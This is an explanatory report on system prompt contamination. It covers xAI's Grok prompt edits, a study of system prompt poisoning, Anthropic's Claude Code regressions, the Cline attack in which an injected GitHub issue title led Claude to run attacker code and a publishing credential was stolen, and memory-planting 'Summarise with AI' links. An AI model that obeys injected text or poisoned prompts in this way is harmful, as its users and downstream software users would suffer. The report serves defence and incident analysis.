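Requiring a second person to approve each change makes unauthorised edits harder. This would probably have stopped the February edit, and the May edit if nobody could bypass the rule. But the July code update was apparently authorised, and it brought back the harmful text as a side effect. An approver who saw only the code might have had no reason to think about political correctness. To catch the fault, someone had to read the complete prompt that the updated software sent to the model, or test how the bot replied to hostile posts.

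xAI says it does test the bot's system prompt against a range of X users before release. Its statement does not say whether this particular update went through those tests. After the incident, xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that the fault was gone.

Approval also fails when reviewers mistake a bad instruction for a good one. Before xAI gave its explanation, Willison suspected two lines in the company's published prompt. They instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later blamed different text, but someone could easily have approved these two lines in good faith. Well-meant prompt edits can also lower quality, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in 2026.

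Outsiders have only xAI's account of who authorised each change. The Decoder notes that Musk had repeatedly promoted claims of "white genocide" and asks whether xAI was steering Grok deliberately. His promotion of those claims is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that he ordered the May edit.

### Why one line reaches every conversation

The harness puts the same system prompt at the start of every conversation. A line added to that prompt therefore takes effect as soon as the harness loads it, and the model treats it as an instruction from the operator. A user can object to an answer, but the line is still in the context when the model writes the next one. That probably explains why Grok apologised for talking about South Africa and then did it again.

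Text elsewhere in the context usually affects fewer responses. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X beside a made-up word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". Grok searched X when answering questions, so when a question contained that word, it found his post and replied with a haiku praising an AI product. Willison describes this as a classic indirect prompt injection. Unlike the May edit, Stelzer's trick required no access to xAI's systems, but it depended on a user typing a particular word, which the edit did not.

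Changing a system prompt affects only the products that use it. The May edit applied to the reply bot on X, and xAI says the July fault did not spread to its other services.

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied what an attacker could do with this kind of reach. They define the attack as follows:

∃ s_p, X such that f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x) for every x in X

Here s_t is the original system prompt, s_p is the poisoned one, x is a user's message, X is a set of at least one such message, and f gives the model's answer. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if the poisoned prompt changes the answer to every message in some set X. It is too broad to identify an attack, because a developer's harmless improvement that changed a single answer would also qualify. Neither harm nor intent is required.

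In Guo and Cai's study, an attacker can rewrite the system prompt, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw, compromising a third-party library or intercepting traffic between the application and the model. The attacker can also distribute an app that already contains a poisoned prompt. Guo and Cai do not list access by a company's own employees, although xAI blamed an employee for the February incident and promised tighter controls on employees after the May incident.

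They tested four strategies:

- **Direct instructions.** The attacker adds an order such as lowering every score by 0.3 or treating all code as free of vulnerabilities.
- **False examples.** The prompt includes wrong answers for the model to imitate, such as a low happiness score for "It is a sunny day".
- **False examples in a continuing conversation.** The attacker also sends a few opening messages that extend the error to related subjects.
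- **Faulty reasoning.** The examples reach correct answers by a bad method.

One example of faulty reasoning in the prompt is that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The conclusion is right, but the method treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. The same method would make 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the example's answer would approve it.

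Guo and Cai used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were judging emotion in sentences, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, solving logic questions and comparing decimals. They did not try every strategy on every task and model. They imitated a continuing conversation by giving the model the previous five rounds of questions and answers and a summary of anything earlier.

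Direct instructions worked on every model and task. False examples worked best on decimals and had more effect in continuing conversations. Faulty reasoning generally worked on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but it was less reliable on larger reasoning models and worked poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. Guo and Cai suggest that the larger reasoning models sometimes detected the contradiction and hesitated, while the smaller model could not follow the bad method properly.

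They also tried to protect DeepSeek-V3 through the user's message. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. Spelling out the correct method could prevent the error in the decimal task, but hints about likely security flaws did not correct the code checks. Most users wouldn't know they needed to supply a method.

The results are mostly qualitative. Guo and Cai rate each combination as highly, partly or not effective, without giving attack success rates or sample sizes. A model can be expected to obey a clear order in its system prompt, since operators depend on that. The faulty reasoning is more worrying because it can look correct to a person reading the prompt. But the study assumes the attacker already controls the prompt, so it shows what he could do with that control and provides little evidence of how easily he could get it.

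### Review and monitoring after May

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. IT-Online reports that the company also promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

The July failure came less than eight weeks later. A code update brought the old text back, and nobody is known to have bypassed approval, so the failure does not prove that the new review rules were useless. But xAI had not specified the rules, and in their letter of July 21, the members of Congress asked which checks it had introduced.

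xAI's record on monitoring is worse. The July update went live late at night, and xAI says it noticed bad replies the next morning. If it noticed them before noon, the bot stayed on for at least three more hours. Someone monitoring the bot overnight might have acted sooner, although xAI does not say when the first bad replies appeared. xAI later announced more monitoring tools and pre-release processes, again without details.

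### Checking the published prompt against the live one

xAI deserves some credit for publishing prompts at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic did so for their main systems. Anthropic's published prompts cover its Claude website and mobile apps but not its API, the service through which other software uses the model.

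VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's promise that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". But Willison found that the published history had never included the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

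Automatic publication would remove some mistakes, but outsiders would still have to trust that xAI published everything. They can ask a chatbot to repeat its prompt, but this method is unreliable. When a user tried it with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, the output was a message that it could not show the prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault, and that some of the text it displayed might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

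Outsiders can also run the published prompt on the same model and compare its answers with the live bot's. A large difference would be suspicious, but small ones could come from chance or different search results. xAI also adds its own text to requests made through its API, which makes the comparison harder. The Future of Life Institute lists that text among the published prompts, but readers can't confirm that the list is complete. Accidental leaks sometimes reveal other prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found instructions on Grok's website for several characters, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories. The institute's later list of published prompts includes none for these characters.

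Regulators may get better access to system prompts, because the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to provide the prompt in a report on each model. But a copy filed at launch would not show an edit made months later.

The repository also appears to have fallen behind. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave September 2 as the date of its last update. As of May 31, 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, on a site that tracks software projects, listed the latest change as six months old, though it still described the repository as "actively updated". It is unclear whether xAI has resumed updates since then. Its newer models include Grok 4.7, which Gray Swan tested for cheating, so a repository unchanged since late 2025 would be badly out of date. Unofficial collections partly fill the gap. *System Prompts Leaks*, for example, includes prompts for Grok 4.2, but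 extracted text is also hard to verify.

xAI has been more open with Grok Build, its coding agent. In July 2026 it released the agent's code, including the main system prompt, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders from their computers. People who run that code themselves can see what their copy sends to the model, though not whether xAI's servers add anything.

Even a complete system prompt would not explain everything Grok does. After xAI removed the February line, The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer than before. According to xAI, the prompt had not changed again, so The Decoder suspected additional training or another control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those controls too.

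xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against dangerous requests. xAI also uses them to tell its models not to deceive people, so an unreviewed edit could remove a safety measure as well as change the bot's politics. The framework lists several kinds of information that xAI may publish, including test results and employee surveys, but does not include system prompts.

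## Three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a harness that lets a Claude model read a programmer's files, run commands and edit code. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become forgetful and careless. These problems were harder to identify than Grok's obvious, public failures, and Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain them. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect businesses that called the same models directly through the API.

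| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Changed a harness setting |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Removed text from the context |
| Word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Added text to the context |

Only the word limits were prompt contamination in the strict sense, because only they added an unwanted instruction to the context. Nobody attacked Anthropic, and the company does not describe any of the changes as unauthorised.

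### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each API request, which controls how much reasoning the Claude model writes before it answers. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high, but the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic decided the speed was worth the loss of quality, so it made medium effort the default and explained why in a message inside the product. It later called this the wrong tradeoff.

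A small average loss can be a large loss for some users. Suppose 90% of test tasks are easy and the model does equally well on them at either setting, while its success rate on the hard 10% falls from 60% to 40%. The overall score drops by only two points, but a programmer who works mostly on hard problems would see the model solve a third fewer of them.

Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic redesigned the program several times to make the option more visible, but most stayed on medium. On April 7 the company restored high effort as the default.

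### A bug that erased the model's reasons

The model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Anthropic caches recently processed conversations to save time and money. If a user is away long enough, the conversation drops out of the cache and the system has to process all of it again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make this reprocessing cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

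The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Once a session had been idle for an hour, each new request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

Suppose the agent is repairing the online shop's discount function and decides to leave one file alone because the accounting software depends on it. After the deletion, the model can still see the file and its own earlier edits, but not its reason for leaving the file alone. A few steps later, it may try to fix the file and break the accounting software.

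A bad instruction tends to push many answers in the same direction, and someone who reads the prompt can find and delete it. When the model's earlier reasoning is lost instead, the prompt has no bad line to find. The model has to guess at what is missing, so the symptoms vary, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. To fix the problem, the harness has to restore the lost reasoning from a copy, or the model has to work it out again.

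The bug probably also cost users money. A cache can reuse a conversation only up to its first change, so deleting earlier reasoning made the system reprocess everything after it. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic described these idle sessions as a corner case. But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

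### How a word limit lowered the quality of code

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The line also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

This limit can affect the agent's work as well as its style, because a language model works from its own earlier text, including the notes it writes between tool calls. After reading several files, the agent in the shop example might write: "The discount function is wrong, but checkout also applies the discount again, and the refund page copies checkout's total, so all three need changing before the tests mean anything." That note has 29 words. To stay within 25, the model might leave out the refund page, and its notes would then contain no reminder to change it. A short final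 answer might also omit a warning that the agent hadn't run one of the tests.

Anthropic does not explain exactly how the instruction did harm, but it says the extra length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, which fits this account. The limit did not apply to the model's separate reasoning, so the model could in principle have done the same work there. But when it writes little or no reasoning on a turn, the notes may be the only place it works anything out.

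The instruction also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written it to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt, as xAI had on Grok's, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. Detecting a drop that small requires many test tasks, and Anthropic gives no sample size. It also reports a drop on only one evaluation, so the result is modest evidence, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

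InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits and may come from other lines that Anthropic never promised to delete.

### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual ones. The lower default effort level affected people who had not chosen a level themselves, while the caching bug affected people who returned to an old session. None of the three changes was live for about six days in April, so a user could have seen the tool recover and then get worse again within a week.

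Many employees used a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested a public build. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

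Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong and later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Many customers suspected that Anthropic had cut quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. That denial can be true of the models even though Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results from Claude Code in March.

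### What one customer measured

Some of the best outside evidence came from a customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published a version with the same totals, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and explains in it that the data came from his own work and that Claude wrote the report. The figures therefore describe one very heavy user with four software projects.

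| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows count what the agent did, so they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. An agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break something. Anthropic's account partly supports these results, since the reduction in reasoning from March 4 could plausibly have made the agent less thorough. Interruptions rose again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, from March 24 to April 1, which overlaps with the first week of the caching bug. The data end before the word limits appeared.

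But the steepest decline came before any of the three changes. The agent read 5.2 files per edit in the week of February 9 and 2.8 the week after. The estimated length of the model's reasoning also fell by about two-thirds by late February. It barely changed when Anthropic lowered the default effort, from about 560 characters in the first days of March to about 600 after March 12. Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, so a change of model could explain some of this, but the analysis does not separate the models.

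The reasoning figures are also indirect. Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning text in early March, so benvanik estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimate is therefore fairly good for the earlier period, but applying it after the text disappeared assumes that the relationship did not change.

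A more widely quoted figure is weaker evidence. He wrote a script that stopped the agent from quitting early when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he added each phrase after seeing the model use it, so the earlier zero may only mean that he had not needed the script yet. The daily counts also add up to 176 and the category counts to 149, rather than 173.

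The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. After March 8, however, the estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them, and some hourly figures are based on very few samples. Anthropic's account does not confirm rationing.

Adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, may have been a fourth cause. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, read five transcripts from a user and replied on Hacker News as bcherny. All the requests had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. The model had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and said his team was investigating. One user who switched the feature off reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results. Anthropic did not mention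 the feature in its later explanation.

### The server faults of 2025 and the new promises

Anthropic had gone through something similar the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three bugs in the systems that run its models:

- a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour;
- a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers;
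- a compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

These faults did reach the API, so a business that had built its own harness could get worse answers from an unchanged model. They were hard to diagnose for familiar reasons: the bugs overlapped, users saw different symptoms, and the company's evaluations did not detect the problems users reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Those checks might have missed the 2026 faults unless they also covered Claude Code, because the servers were running the models correctly then.

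In 2026 Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through a trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version, and the company has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. The broader tests address the word limits most directly. Having staff use the public version should help more with the caching bug, particularly if they return to old sessions.

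### A pinned model inside a changing product

Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, so a programmer who used claude-sonnet-4-6 from March 3 to April 20 would have had the same model throughout. In Claude Code, that model could still have reasoned less, lost its earlier reasoning and had a new limit on its notes.

Pinning the product takes more work. Standard installations of Claude Code update themselves in the background, although users can turn this off or choose a delayed release channel. Even then, the program can fetch feature flags, which are switches Anthropic controls remotely. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists a setting, added on November 6, that stops this. According to InfoQ, users on Reddit also say that Claude Code sends some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, so the model a user chooses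 may not do all the work.

Staying on one version of Claude Code also preserves that version's faults. A team that stopped updating in early April would have kept the caching bug until it installed the repaired version.

Users also need to know when the prompt changes. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompts Anthropic publishes do not include Claude Code's. Outsiders keep their own record, and by June 2026 Piebald (2026) had logged prompt changes across 216 versions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic has since cut the main prompt by 80% because its newer models work better with fewer instructions.

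## From a GitHub issue title to an unauthorised Cline release

Anthropic's own updates caused the faults in Claude Code. On February 17, 2026, an outsider published an update to another coding agent, Cline, under its makers' name. For about eight hours, people who installed Cline's command-line tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The outsider probably got the credential needed to publish the update by writing instructions into the title of a bug report, although nobody has published proof of every step.

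### From reading issues to publishing software

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. On December 21, 2025, they added a workflow (an automated job on GitHub's servers) that passed each new issue to Claude for a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands on the server. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

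Cline had taken some precautions. The workflow could read the code but not change it, and it held no publishing credentials. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an attacker could get around these limits:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper program before continuing. The installer runs the attacker's code automatically, so Claude has no chance to inspect it. The attacker now controls the temporary machine that runs the workflow.
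2. That code fills the repository's cache, where GitHub stores files so that workflows can reuse them. The workflow isn't allowed to overwrite cached files, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes.
3. The code then saves tampered files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looks for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow loads those files. The attacker's code is now running in a workflow that holds publishing credentials, and it can copy them.
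5. With the copied credentials, the attacker can publish a release as Cline.

The cache connected a workflow with few permissions to one with many. Any workflow on the main branch could write to it, including workflows that didn't need it. GitHub deleted excess files only once every 24 hours until November 20, 2025, when it began deleting them immediately. This change let an attacker finish steps 2 and 3 within minutes.

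The nightly workflow published only test versions, but its credentials also worked for ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied each credential to the publisher, not to a single extension. npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line tool, tied its credential to a package, and Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, using Claude Opus 4.5, and says it worked every time. He does not say how many times he tried it, and the test he describes covers only step 1.

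### A report that went unanswered

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, and received only an automatic ticket number. On February 9 he published his findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Someone had already tried the attack on January 28, 12 days before the disclosure. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), Bargury describes using an AI security tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity, where he recovered the original title of an issue that a stranger had opened on Cline's repository that day. The title was an instruction to Claude to install a program from the stranger's own copy of the code. The stranger closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error".

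Bargury concludes that the stranger copied Khan's method. Khan's test repository had been public, and the new title used the same invented package name as some of his tests. This is good evidence of copying, although Khan points out that another security company had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration. In a later update, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had not openly tested Cline's real repository.

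### How much of the route is proven

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue could make Claude run code | Cline's description of its settings; Khan's test on a copy | Confirmed |
| Someone tried this on the real repository | The issue title Bargury recovered | Confirmed |
| Claude followed the instruction there | Success on Khan's copy | Inferred |
| Someone tampered with the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly workflow | Inferred, with good evidence |
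| The npm credential leaked from that workflow | The order of events | Inferred |
| Someone used Cline's npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's account; npm's record of the release | Confirmed |
| The same person carried out every step | Timing | Inferred |

The failures happened between January 31 and February 3 and matched a known sign of a malfunction in Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks. But a failed run does not show that anyone obtained a credential. Khan considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

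Bargury is more confident, but he has no direct evidence of the theft either. The stranger had deleted the files containing the code that would have run. Bargury writes in one place that he could not recover them and in another that one had been recovered, and he never shows what the code did.

On February 10, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. This email may be the best sign that the credentials leaked before February 17. The claim is more believable because Cline had failed to cancel its npm credential.

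Cline's postmortem says that an attacker could have used this route and that a third party used the credential, but it does not say how the third party got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* present the full route as fact. That route is the most likely explanation, but Cline would have to release its workflow logs to confirm it or rule it out.

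### Why the npm credential still worked

Removing the workflow stopped new injections, but any credential someone had already copied would keep working until Cline cancelled it. Cline replaced the credentials for both extension marketplaces on February 9. npm uses a token, a string of characters, to authorise publishing, and Cline deleted the wrong one. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

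Khan forwarded the anonymous warning, and on February 11 Cline replied that it had cancelled every old token, and that it had checked all releases up to February 9 and found none unauthorised. That may well have been correct, but checking past releases can't show whether someone still has a working token. Cline could have tried the old token to see whether npm rejected it. Under its new procedure, Cline must check the credential itself and no longer relies on a management page alone.

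### Eight hours of version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. SafeDep compared it with version 2.2.3 and found changes in only one file, which had a new version number and an extra instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline itself was unchanged, so a regression test of its coding ability would not have detected the problem.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and at 11:30 deprecated 2.3.0, marking it as a version not to use. By then, 2.3.0 had been downloaded about 4,000 times.

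This was roughly the number of downloads Cline would expect in eight ordinary hours. Plate (2026) reports 418,545 downloads over 30 days in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, or about 4,650 per eight hours. The attacker did not need to persuade anyone to install the package, because it went out through Cline's normal release channel. If downloads came at an even rate, withdrawing the release when StepSecurity flagged it would have limited them to about 120.

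The Next Web says OpenClaw reached roughly 4,000 developer systems, but the number of downloads can differ from the number of computers because an automated build system can download the same package many times.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous the unwanted program was. Likhith calls it a high-value foothold because OpenClaw can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background. Plate considers the impact low because the release neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service. Plate's point matters more here because it concerns what this release did, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running.

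Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low, but Bargury objects that it could hardly be higher. The low rating suits the known effect, though Bargury's objection is reasonable given the access an attacker could have gained. Cline's editor extension had more than five million installs, and its credentials were also exposed until February 9. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of the extension, but an attacker who had stolen those credentials in late January could have sent malicious code to many more people.

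Version numbers made the recovery easier. Cline could tell users which release was affected and compare it with its predecessor file by file. Because 2.4.0 had a higher number, an ordinary update replaced the bad release. But the update did not remove OpenClaw, which users had to uninstall separately. Plate found that users could still download the bad package after Cline had deprecated it.

Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected. Likhith recommends waiting two days before adopting a new release, which would also have protected users here. StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces such a delay, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. A fixed wait can also delay urgent security fixes.

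### The instruction inside Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker had used an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for the Visual Studio Code editor to deliver instructions to an AI agent. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

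The code ran when a user opened the extension and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. A syntax error made the call fail. Nudge Security says the injected commands could in theory have damaged users' files and cloud resources. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any customer's systems.

AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, replaced the token and released 1.85.0. Withdrawing it prevented new installations but left the code on computers that already had it, so AWS told customers to stop using 1.84.0 and update. Its bulletin does not include the number of installations.

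AWS also had to revise its account. According to a copy posted elsewhere, its original July 23 bulletin said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no users were affected. AWS has since replaced this wording, and by July 25 it had acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. Customers who read only the original could reasonably have thought that the code had never reached them.

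The Amazon Q attacker compromised a release to give an agent instructions, while the Cline attacker apparently did the reverse, giving an agent instructions to compromise a release. Both agents could run commands. A spelling or punctuation error by an attacker is a poor safeguard, and the next attackers did not make the same one. Snyk reports that in August 2025, malicious versions of a developer tool called Nx used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q to search victims' computers and steal data.

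### What a signed release can prove

Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub workflows that use short-lived credentials, so there is no long-lived npm token for an attacker to steal. Each release carries a provenance attestation, a signed record that links it to a specific version of the source code and a specific workflow run.

Plate found that Cline had already set up signed publishing by February 17 but apparently had not disabled publishing with an ordinary token. npm therefore accepted the attacker's unsigned release. The missing signature was one of the irregularities that led StepSecurity to flag version 2.3.0 quickly. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had been signed, but the practice may have been fairly new, because the nightly workflow had held an npm token in January.

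Signed publishing would not necessarily have stopped someone who controlled the release workflow. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, according to a summary of Linsley's *Postmortem*. The attacker tampered with a shared cache, as Khan had described in Cline's case, but took over TanStack's release process without stealing an npm token. According to InfoQ, the attacker got in through a proposed code change, and no AI agent was involved. The malicious packages had valid provenance because TanStack's own workflow had published them.

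Two similar attacks followed. In June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious packages, and Unit 42 notes that their certificates were accurate. In July, poisoned packages from the AsyncAPI project also carried valid signatures (Microsoft, 2026). A provenance record identifies the workflow that published a package but cannot show that the code is safe.

For this reason, Cline's decision to stop using the cache in its publishing workflows may matter as much as the signatures. Since June 26, 2026, GitHub has also blocked workflows that outsiders can trigger in certain ways from writing to the main branch's cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. It is unclear whether this covers workflows triggered by a new issue.

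### The permission that mattered most

Removing Claude's shell access would have broken Khan's attack chain at step 1. Claude could still have misread a malicious title and written a foolish reply, but it could not have installed the attacker's program. Sorting issues does not require permission to run any command, and both Khan and Snyk recommend removing that permission. Cline's postmortem describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

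Restricting who could trigger the workflow would have been a weaker fix. If only Cline's staff could trigger it, the agent could not respond to most of the public, as it was meant to. The Next Web also describes an attack on Anthropic's GitHub tool that gets around such a limit by editing a trusted person's issue after the workflow starts but before Claude reads it.

Human review of incoming issues can also miss injected instructions. Microsoft's security researchers found injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. In one example (Microsoft, 2026), the attacker put the instruction in a comment that was hidden on the web page but included in the text the model read.

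Other restrictions would have limited the damage after the agent started running the attacker's code. Without the shared cache, the attacker would have been confined to a temporary machine with no publishing credentials, although Cline's API key for Claude would still have been at risk. If nightly test releases had used separate packages and credentials, a stolen nightly token could not have published an ordinary version of Cline. Khan recommended both changes, as well as removing the agent's shell access, so that the security of releases would not depend on the model recognising every malicious title.

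## Contaminated memories, documents and tool descriptions

The attack on Cline worked only if Claude obeyed the issue title immediately. Contaminated text can also take effect weeks later, if the harness stores it and loads it into new conversations. The harness may store it as a memory about the user, as a document in a searchable collection, or in a tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. By then the model no longer sees the web page or email that the text came from, so a line that would have looked suspicious on a stranger's website now looks like something the user said.

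### From a summary button to a biased recommendation

The manager of the online shop is reading a blog post about returns by Parcelwing, a courier company invented for this example. She clicks a "Summarise with AI" button under the post. The link opens her usual assistant with a message already filled in, which asks for a summary and then tells the assistant to remember Parcelwing as a trusted source on deliveries. The assistant gives her a decent summary and also saves a memory: "The user trusts Parcelwing for delivery advice."

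Six weeks later she asks which courier the shop should use for returns. The harness searches her saved memories for couriers and puts that line into the context. The assistant sees only an apparent preference, so it ranks Parcelwing first and plays down a cheaper rival. She signs a contract with Parcelwing, and the assistant saves a second memory, this time a true one, that the shop uses Parcelwing, which will support the next recommendation.

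The button gets around the ranking of roles that developers train into their models, because the link puts the courier's words into the user's own message. A model that ignores instructions in a web page will still follow instructions from its user.

### What Microsoft counted

Real businesses have tried this, and Microsoft (2026) calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Most of the prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source, and the most aggressive included a full sales pitch to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET,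 a ready-made package for adding buttons with such links to a website.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any recommendation changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, are hypothetical.

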